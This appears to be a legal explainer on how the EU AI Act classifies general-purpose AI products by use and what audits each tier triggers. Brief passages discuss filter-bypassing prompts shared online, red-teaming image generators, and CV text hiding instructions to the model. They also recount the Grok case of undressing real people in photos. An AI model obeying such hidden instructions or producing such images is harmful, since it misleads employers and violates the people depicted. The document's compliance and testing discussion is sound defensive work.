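# Auditing general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act: how a model's use decides its risk category

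## The Act's risk tiers and its separate rules for models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations at the time. The Act applies to businesses and public bodies in the Union, and to those outside it that sell AI there or whose AI's output is used there. Its duties increase with risk, which depends largely on how the AI is used. Software that filters spam carries almost no duties, while software that ranks job applicants carries many. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, so its auditor needs to know exactly what the Act classifies.

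### Models, systems and general-purpose systems

The Act depends on a distinction between AI models and the products built with them, which everyday talk about "an AI" blurs. The European Commission's guidance quotes a definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

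An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles (reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Under *Recital 100* of the AI Act, a system that contains a general-purpose AI model counts as a general-purpose AI system if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is such a system, while the GPT model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. A recruitment product that uses the same model only to rank CVs is an ordinary AI system with one purpose.

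The Act's risk tiers apply to systems. Recital 5, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, ties the harm AI may cause to its "specific application, use, and level of technological development". A model not yet put to any use has no application to grade. High-risk status for stand-alone systems therefore depends on their intended purpose and on their use in areas the law lists in advance, in line with Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 52*. The mention of technological development also leaves room for assessing AI by its capability, as the Act does for models.

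General-purpose AI systems go through the same risk tiers as any other system, and their versatility does not by itself put them in a higher one. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the same tiers apply because the Act's chapter on models does not cover these systems. They can be high-risk by themselves or as a component of someone else's high-risk system. Because of the second possibility, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*, their providers should cooperate closely with the companies that build on them.

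### Providers, deployers and purposes

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but people who use one in a purely personal, non-professional way are not deployers. A clinic that offers its patients a chatbot is therefore a deployer, while a patient who asks the same chatbot about a rash at home is not. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's print of the Act as amended, gives both definitions. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes that an organisation can hold both roles at once. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and then uses it would be both.

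"Intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Classification therefore starts from the provider's own description of the use.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks that may emerge under such misuse. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, does not mention it.

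### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the four risk tiers as a pyramid: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

Article 5 bans the practices in the top risk tier, nine of them by the Commission's count. They include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The newest ban covers AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for that purpose. Whatever use the system's manual describes, a provider also breaks the ban by marketing it without adequate safeguards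 if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

The tier below banned uses is high risk, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can fall into it. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product that the EU legislation listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Medical devices are the usual example. Second, a system is generally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and public benefits, law enforcement, and migration. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Providers of high-risk systems must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management,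 data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform anyone they expose to emotion recognition.

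Everything else falls into the last tier, which the Commission says includes a large share of the AI in use. For this tier, the Act encourages voluntary codes and places a general duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but it adds almost nothing else. Data protection, consumer and employment law still apply.

"Limited" and "minimal" are common labels for risk tiers, but the Act defines neither. The Parliament's research service puts "transparency risks" on the third level of its pyramid, which is closer to the law. A system can have duties from more than one level, although the pyramid suggests that each system sits on only one. For example, a chatbot that assesses whether someone qualifies for a public benefit is high-risk, and it must also disclose that it is an AI. The rules for emotion recognition also depend on the setting. An employer may not use it to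 gauge the mood of staff, while a shop that uses it on customers has a high-risk system and must inform them.

### The parallel classification of models

Alongside the tiers, Chapter V of the Act sorts general-purpose models into two classes. All providers have a basic set of duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It also ties it to effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale through products built on the models. The European Parliament summarises the law as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. When a company sells a product built on its own model, the model duties continue to apply "in addition to those for AI systems" (recital 97). Because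 the two classifications are separate, a product in the lowest tier may use a model with systemic risk, and a high-risk product may use a less capable model without it.

### Several kinds of check, no single audit

The Act spreads auditing across several procedures. A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before selling it. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the requirements. Depending on the case, either the provider or an outside organisation, called a notified body, carries out this assessment. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Once a system is on the market, its provider must monitor it, and public authorities can demand information and carry out inspections. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises models and some of the systems built on them,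 may also appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to assist it.

These checks differ in who performs them and in what they examine, which may be a model, a finished product or an organisation's procedures. Below, "audit" means any structured check of a system or model against stated criteria, whether the provider, an independent body or an authority performs it. Readers can learn little from a claim that a chatbot "passed an audit" unless they know who checked it, against which criteria and for which use.

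### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, with tiers for unacceptable, high and limited risk and no chapter on general-purpose models. That design suited the AI products of the time, most of which performed a single task. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the draft six days later, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology at europeansources.info.

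Scholars disagreed about how the Act should treat general-purpose AI. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that a scheme based on intended purpose could not work for systems that are built for no particular context and that very large numbers of people can use for their own purposes. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected to the Council's draft, which would have extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems because someone might use them for a high-risk purpose. They wanted minimum standards for all large generative models, and high-risk duties only for concrete high-risk applications.

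The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept the tiers based on use and added a chapter on models. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

The EU has since amended the Act, before its high-risk rules began to apply. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. (The Parliament's timeline puts its adoption on 29 May, but the regulation itself records a Parliament position of 16 June and a Council decision of 29 June.) The amendment added the ban on intimate imagery, narrowed what counts as a safety component, gave the AI Office wider powers over systems, and postponed the high-risk rules.

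The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that the tools for compliance were not ready. In 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Article 6 also required the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, which DLA Piper still lists as a draft.

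### What applies now and what comes later

| Rules | Start date | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5, except the newest | 2 February 2025 | In application |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | In application, with extra time for older models |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | In application |
| Marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In application |
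| Ban on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In application |
| High-risk rules for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk rules for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

An employer that uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants in December 2026 thus has no high-risk duties under the Act, even though the Act lists this kind of tool as high-risk.

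Products and models that were on sale before a start date get further relief. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025), but the bans apply to every system regardless of when it was released. For high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amending regulation, one unit sold in time covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. If the tool's underlying model gets regular updates, how long the exemption lasts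 depends on what authorities come to regard as a significant change.

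## One model in eight uses: how the tier changes

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that writes text, generates images, and accepts photographs, video and sound as input. Eight product teams license it. One builds a tool that drafts internal emails, and another builds a customer-service chatbot. The other six build tools that rank job applicants, reformat CVs, help doctors read scans, advise voters, monitor employees' moods and edit photographs. All eight products use the same model, but they range from the lowest risk tier to the list of banned practices.

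### The order of questions

Five questions, in this order, settle where each product belongs:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice? If it does, the other questions fall away.
2. Is the system a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does the product need an assessment by an outside body? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
3. Does the system's intended purpose include a use that Annex III lists? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless an exception applies.
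4. Does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply? They are open only to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, and only if the system does not profile people.
5. Does Article 50 require the provider or the deployer to disclose or mark anything? This question applies to every system that Article 5 does not ban, whether or not it is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to high-risk status. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. According to the draft, a provider must classify its system before putting it on the market. The Commission also treats the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so a use that only resembles a listed one is not covered unless the Commission formally adds it.

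### Drafting emails and answering customers

The email tool is the simplest case. It falls in the lowest tier because Article 5 does not ban it, it is not part of a regulated product, and Annex III has no entry for office correspondence. Its provider must still mark the generated text under Article 50(2). That provision exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, such as a spelling corrector, but a tool that composes a whole message from a one-line instruction appears to do more. The firm whose staff use the tool has no duty under Article 50.

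The tool's tier changes if it starts to assess the people who write the emails. *Employment*, the European Commission's page of official workplace examples, describes a law firm whose system combines billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails into a score for each associate and uses the scores to allocate client work. That system is high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers decisions about working relationships and the monitoring of workers. An email assistant already has data on how quickly each person replies. If its provider adds a report on response times for managers to use in allocating work, the product moves up two tiers.

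The customer-service chatbot also passes the first three questions, as long as it only answers questions about orders and returns. Under Article 50(1), its provider must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and the text it generates needs the same marking as the emails. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that Article 50 applies to systems rather than models, so it covers companies that build on someone else's model. The Commission published its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as non-binding but meant to shape how national authorities enforce the article.

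Suppose a bank now extends the chatbot so that it asks customers about their income and debts and estimates whether they could repay a loan. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers assessments of a natural person's creditworthiness, so the chatbot becomes high-risk, and it must still disclose that it is an AI. It would not be high-risk if it instead asked a finance director about a company's balance sheet to estimate whether the company could repay. The European Commission takes the same view of assessing owners who personally back a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but does not treat a system as high-risk if it scores a small business from business data alone.

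### Ranking job applicants

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people. In one of the European Commission's examples, which closely matches the invented product, a tool compares CVs with a job description and returns scores, labels such as "high fit", or a list of the top five candidates. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The Commission warns that it could rank candidates lower if they are of a certain gender or have disabilities.

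Under the European Commission's draft, requiring a recruiter to approve every shortlist does not change this result, because classification depends on the system's purpose and a human reviewer does not alter that purpose. Article 14 also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so adding a reviewer is a way to comply with the high-risk rules, not to avoid them. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

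Human review may not catch a tool's errors, which is a practical reason for being strict here. In the Commission's example of a background-check tool, human review is formally part of the process, but applicants labelled "high risk" may drop out before a caseworker opens their files. A reviewer who sees only the remaining applicants cannot correct a wrong label.

The tier depends on who uses the system. A jobseeker may use the model to tailor her CV to a vacancy, or to rank vacancies by how well they suit her. The European Commission places both tools outside point 4(a) because the candidate controls them, not the employer. If an employment agency runs a system that suggests vacancies to the same jobseeker, that system is high-risk because it affects which jobs she sees. The agency's system and her own ranking tool could use the same model and almost the same prompt. An employer that sets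 up a general chatbot to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

### Reformatting CVs and the four exceptions

Now take a product that only copies the contents of CVs into a standard layout. It is part of recruitment, so the Commission starts from point 4(a) here too. Article 6(3) then offers four ways out, and meeting one of them is enough:

- Article 6(3)(a) exempts a narrow procedural task. The system may sort school applications by the grade applied for, check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or schedule interviews. It may not attach a score, or label documents as more or less useful.
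- Article 6(3)(b) exempts a system that improves the result of human work already completed, for example by polishing a finished text or flagging contradictions in it. The improvement may not produce a materially different result or alter anyone's rights or economic position.
- Article 6(3)(c) exempts a system that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A company may, for instance, search anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias. People must have finished the original assessments, and the system may not replace or influence those assessments without proper human review.
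- Article 6(3)(d) exempts a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before an assessment begins. Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory. Recommending how to decide a particular claim is not.

The four exceptions all rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to read these exceptions narrowly, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. In its view, a provider whose system fits none of the four cannot avoid the high-risk category by showing that the remaining risk is small.

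The CV formatter does fit an exception. The European Commission's examples include a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites Article 6(3)(d), the exception for preparatory tasks. The slip doesn't change the result, because the draft guidelines allow both exceptions to apply when a narrow task comes before the assessment.

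Profiling rules out all four exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission breaks it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Those aspects include performance at work, health, reliability and likely behaviour. The exceptions are for systems that leave the evaluation of people to others. A system that profiles people evaluates them itself, so the Act treats it as high-risk however small its task. Sorting people by age or height, without drawing any conclusion about them, is not necessarily profiling.

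A formatter that moves dates, employers and qualifications into fixed columns does not evaluate applicants. If the team adds a column for the model's estimate of each applicant's reliability, the exception no longer applies. This change may take only one more line in a language model's prompt, so an auditor should check the instructions and output as well as the product description. It is harder to decide whether the exception applies when the model infers a label such as "senior" from a work history.

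The person profiled does not have to be the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring. Article 6(3)(c) could exempt that task, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

A provider cannot keep the exemption by splitting a product into parts, either. Where several systems together influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission classifies the combination as one system. It does the same for AI agents that work together through linked actions. A formatter that feeds its columns into a ranking tool may therefore lose its exemption, even though its own code has not changed. A formatter can keep the exemption if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the assessment.

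### A diagnostic aid and the new definition of a safety component

The fifth team sells hospitals software that examines scans and suggests a diagnosis. Its classification depends on Article 6(1), not Annex III. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, one of the laws in Annex I, software that its maker intends for diagnosis is a medical device and generally needs an assessment by a notified body. The software then meets both conditions of Article 6(1), because it is itself a regulated product and needs outside assessment. The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply to this route, so the software stays high-risk even if its task is narrow and a doctor makes every decision.

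If the provider intends the same model only to book appointments at the clinic, the software is not a medical device and Article 6(1) does not apply. This part of the classification depends on another branch of law, so if the EU changed which medical devices need outside assessment, some AI systems would enter or leave the high-risk tier without any amendment to the AI Act.

Article 6(1) also covers AI that is only a component of a regulated product, if it is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed that concept by defining "safety function". A safety component is still a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. But a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. In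 the recitals, the Parliament and Council explain that the old wording was too unclear and could have made systems high-risk without good reason. They add that being built into a regulated product does not by itself give an AI system a safety function.

Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the test. Under paragraph 1a, AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Paragraph 1b makes such AI a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1c excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

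In an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, a model has a safety function if it warns a nurse about a dangerous dose, but not if it only explains how to change the display language. If it also explains how to set the flow rate, the provider may call this user assistance, but a wrong answer could still lead to an overdose. Under paragraph 1b, the consequence of failure matters, so the provider's label does not decide whether the model has a safety function, and an auditor needs to know what happens when the model gives a wrong answer.

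### A chatbot that gives voting advice

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems meant to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. It excludes tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software for planning campaign logistics. The European Commission gives voter-advice applications as an example of a covered system. These ask people about their political views and name the party or candidate that best matches their answers. If the invented model powers such an application, the application is high-risk, whether a party or an advocacy group runs it and whether or not it changes anyone's vote.

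(A static questionnaire with fixed scoring would escape, but for a more basic reason: it does not infer anything, so it is not an AI system. The model's ability to interpret a voter's free-text answers brings the product under the Act in the first place.)

Small changes to the product can change its risk tier. An election authority's chatbot that only explains where and when to vote is not high-risk, though it must disclose that it is an AI. A chatbot that argues for a candidate is high-risk. A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review is not high-risk, because voters do not interact with it. A tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written is also not high-risk, because the Commission would exempt it under Article 6(3)(b) as an improvement of completed human work.

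General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people ask them about all kinds of subjects. The European Commission would leave them outside point 8(b) if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as clearly replying that they cannot give voting advice. A chatbot that provides only neutral information about procedures, parties and candidates also falls outside the point.

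The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a critique from a network of organisations that support democracy, concludes that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter-advice tool. The network welcomes that reading but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting", and asks the Commission to state which safeguards are enough. The network expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

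The criticism is fair, because two ideas in the draft are hard to reconcile. The Commission insists that a system must be directed at electoral influence, not just "incidentally capable of it". A general chatbot that happens to answer a question about parties seems only incidentally capable, yet the Commission makes its exclusion of such chatbots depend on safeguards. Paragraph 12 of the draft connects the two ideas, because it says a general-purpose system can count as intended for high-risk uses that its provider has not consistently excluded.

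It is also unclear how firm a refusal has to be. A chatbot might decline to answer "Whom should I vote for?" but, if the same person then lists her views on tax and migration, name the party that agrees with her most, as a voter-advice application does.

### Reading employees' emotions

A seventh team uses the model to analyse video calls and tell managers which employees seem bored or angry. Article 5(1)(f) bans this use except for medical or safety reasons, so the classification ends at the first question. There is no exception for employee consent or human review.

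A medical or safety reason can exempt an emotion recognition system from the ban in Article 5, but the European Commission notes that the exempt system will normally be high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. The same applies if the company uses the system on its customers. A call centre's voice analysis could therefore be high-risk for the caller and banned for the agent during the same call, so the call centre would need to separate the two voices before analysing either.

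The tier also depends on the kind of data a system uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture, movement and how a person types as biometric, but not the content of typed text. A system that detects anger in a customer's voice is therefore an emotion recognition system, but one that detects it in the text of her complaint is not. Article 5(1)(f) does not itself mention biometric data, but read together with the definition, it probably does not ban a tool that flags an angry tone in employees' written messages. The tool could still be high-risk under point 4(b) if managers use it to monitor and evaluate staff.

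### An image generator that can undress real people

The last product lets a user upload a photograph and type an instruction, and the model produces a realistic edited version. The marketing doesn't mention nudity, but the model was trained on enough images to remove the clothes from a colleague in a photograph if the user asks.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes a case from before the ban. In January 2026, users discovered that Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn ordinary photos posted online into sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors. A ban limited to apps made for this purpose would not have covered Grok. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the new prohibition extends to general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards.

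The test has several parts. Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent to the generation or manipulation. The consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. Article 5(1a) then defines when a provider breaks either ban by putting a system on the market. There are two possibilities:

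- The provider intends the system to generate such material.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

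For deployers, only the purpose of the use counts. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that a designer who uses a badly protected generator for holiday posters does not break the ban, even if it produces prohibited content by accident. Someone who bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to digitally undress a colleague breaks the ban, although the generator's provider may not have.

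The invented photo editor's tier now depends on its safeguards. If the team releases it with no filter and ordinary users can repeatedly obtain nude images of real people, the editor falls under the ban. The team may sell it if they train the model to refuse such requests, check both the instruction and the finished image with classifiers, and set up a way to report abuse, provided these measures work well enough. Only the transparency duties of Article 50 then apply. The filters can therefore move the editor from the top tier to a much lower one, even if the underlying image generator stays the same.

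The Act's recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible measures. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable workarounds that require no significant technical modification. A policy document alone cannot demonstrate to an auditor that the measures work, so someone has to try to obtain the forbidden output and record how often the attempt succeeds.

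Such testing raises a legal difficulty when it concerns child sexual abuse material. The recitals mention red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) as a legitimate activity, but the exemption depends on a defence in national law. For adult imagery, testers can use photographs of people who have given explicit consent.

The classification may also change after release. If users find a prompt that defeats the filter and share it online, the provider must correct the fault as far as is reasonable for the system. A provider that ignores the reports can be in breach even if the software was lawful when sold and has not changed since. Under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the system is distributed, which matters for open-source releases because the provider no longer controls the copies.

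In the ban, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude figure placed on the moon still falls under the rule, while a cartoonish body does not. The ban does not apply to a sexualised picture that leaves the intimate parts covered and shows no explicit activity, however much it distresses the person. Under Article 5(1b), brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background is not manipulation, because it exposes nothing more. An audit would therefore miscount violations if it included every suggestive picture, or only pictures of full nudity.

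Guidance on these points is still incomplete. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices do not cover the new rules, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Meanwhile, providers must judge for themselves what "reproducible" and "significant technical modification" mean. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaching the ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to mark AI-generated output, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

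On 3 December 2026, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the finding shows that a product's presence on the market is no evidence of its legal tier.

### The eight uses side by side

The table gives each product's classification under the amended Act, including the high-risk categories whose duties have not yet begun to apply.

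| Use | Tier | Legal reason | One changed fact that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal emails | Lowest, though the provider must mark generated text | No match in Article 5, Annex I or Annex III; Article 50(2) | It scores how staff handle email, and managers allocate work by the scores: high-risk, Annex III, point 4(b) |
| Customer-service chatbot | Transparency duties | Article 50(1) and (2) | It assesses whether individual customers can repay a loan: high-risk, Annex III, point 5(b) |
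| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a) | Jobseekers run it themselves to rank vacancies: outside point 4(a) |
| Only reformatting CVs | Not high-risk | Exception in Article 6(3)(a) or (d) | It adds an estimate of each applicant's reliability: high-risk, because of profiling |
| Diagnostic aid | High-risk | Article 6(1) and Annex I, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | The provider intends it only for booking appointments: no longer a medical device |
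| Chatbot giving voting advice | High-risk | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 8(b) | It reliably declines to give voting advice: transparency duties only, under the draft guidelines |
| Inferring employees' emotions from video or voice | Banned | Article 5(1)(f) | It analyses customers instead of staff: high-risk, Annex III, point 1(c) |
| Image generator that can undress real people, without adequate safeguards | Banned | Article 5(1)(ba), (bb) and 5(1a) | The provider adds safeguards that reliably prevent such images: transparency duties |

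## Which checks each classification triggers, and who carries them out

A product's tier determines which checks it needs, and the company that sells it usually carries them out itself. Of the eight products in the example, only the diagnostic aid clearly needs an outside organisation to assess it before sale. The CV-ranking tool and the voting-advice chatbot are also high-risk, but their providers may do the assessment themselves.

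### What an auditor would ask for

For the CV-ranking tool, Articles 9 to 15 call for the following evidence:

- Article 9 (risk management): the provider has to identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An auditor would ask for the list of risks, the results of tests against thresholds set in advance, and the reasons for accepting whatever risk remains.
- Article 10 (data): the training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will rank, and the provider must examine them for bias. An auditor would ask where the CVs came from, which groups they cover and what the bias checks found.
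- Article 11 (technical documentation): the file must exist before the tool goes on sale and stay up to date. An auditor would compare it with the version now on sale, including the current prompt and the version of the underlying model.
- Article 12 (logging): the tool must record events automatically. An auditor could pick one rejected applicant and ask the provider to reconstruct from the logs what happened to her CV.
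- Article 13 (instructions): the employer needs to know the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits. An auditor would check whether weaknesses that appeared in testing also appear in the instructions.
- Article 14 (human oversight): recruiters must be able to understand the ranking, disregard it and stop the tool. Useful evidence includes how often they depart from its ranking, since the article warns of people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's output.
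- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): an auditor would ask for error rates on realistic CVs, and for tests of whether a score changes when an applicant rewords a sentence or hides an instruction to the model in white text.

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so two providers could accept different error rates and both believe they comply.

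Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, because a provider can hardly tell whether its tool marks down disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. Under Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, providers may use such data to check for and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article gives a similar permission to deployers, and to providers of other systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias.

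A company that builds on someone else's model lacks part of the evidence. The recruitment firm can test its tool on thousands of CVs, but only the model's developer knows what text the model learned from. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added this duty to the Act's list of finable breaches. The Act does not specify how far Article 10 applies to a licensed model's training data, so an auditor should expect much fuller records of the firm's own test data than of the model's training.

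### High risk rarely means an outside audit

A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets Articles 9 to 15. Under Article 43, the kind of system determines whether an independent auditor has to carry it out.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and elections, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which doesn't require an outside body to see the technical documentation before the sale. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

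The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Here the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (technical standards written at the Commission's request) or common specifications (substitute rules from the Commission) to show that it meets the requirements. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must carry out the assessment under Annex VII.

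The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for the data sets, demand further tests or run its own. If other means of verification have failed, it can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the quality management system periodically. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

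Since most of the standards do not exist yet, a tool that detects irritation in callers' voices would need a notified body, while a tool that scores the same callers for a loan would not, even though a refused loan can harm someone far more than a wrong guess about her mood. Recital 125 attributes the lighter checks in the other seven areas to certifiers' limited experience with risks outside product safety, and calls them suitable for "an initial phase". The Commission can extend outside assessment to those areas through a delegated act, without a new law from the Parliament and the Council.

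A provider that assesses its own system is still legally responsible for its declaration of conformity, and must keep the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. But a CV-ranking tool may be used to reject thousands of people before anyone independent checks it.

### Regulated products

A notified body assesses the diagnostic aid under the procedure in medical device law and also examines it against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, so the provider does not need a separate assessment. Under the amended Article 43(3), this examination includes the provider's quality management system.

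Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The European Parliament and Council require those already working under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV divides designations by product and technology, with a separate code for generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models. A body that has assessed only image classifiers may therefore need a wider designation to assess a hospital tool that runs on a language model.

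Even the product route does not always lead to an outside audit. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

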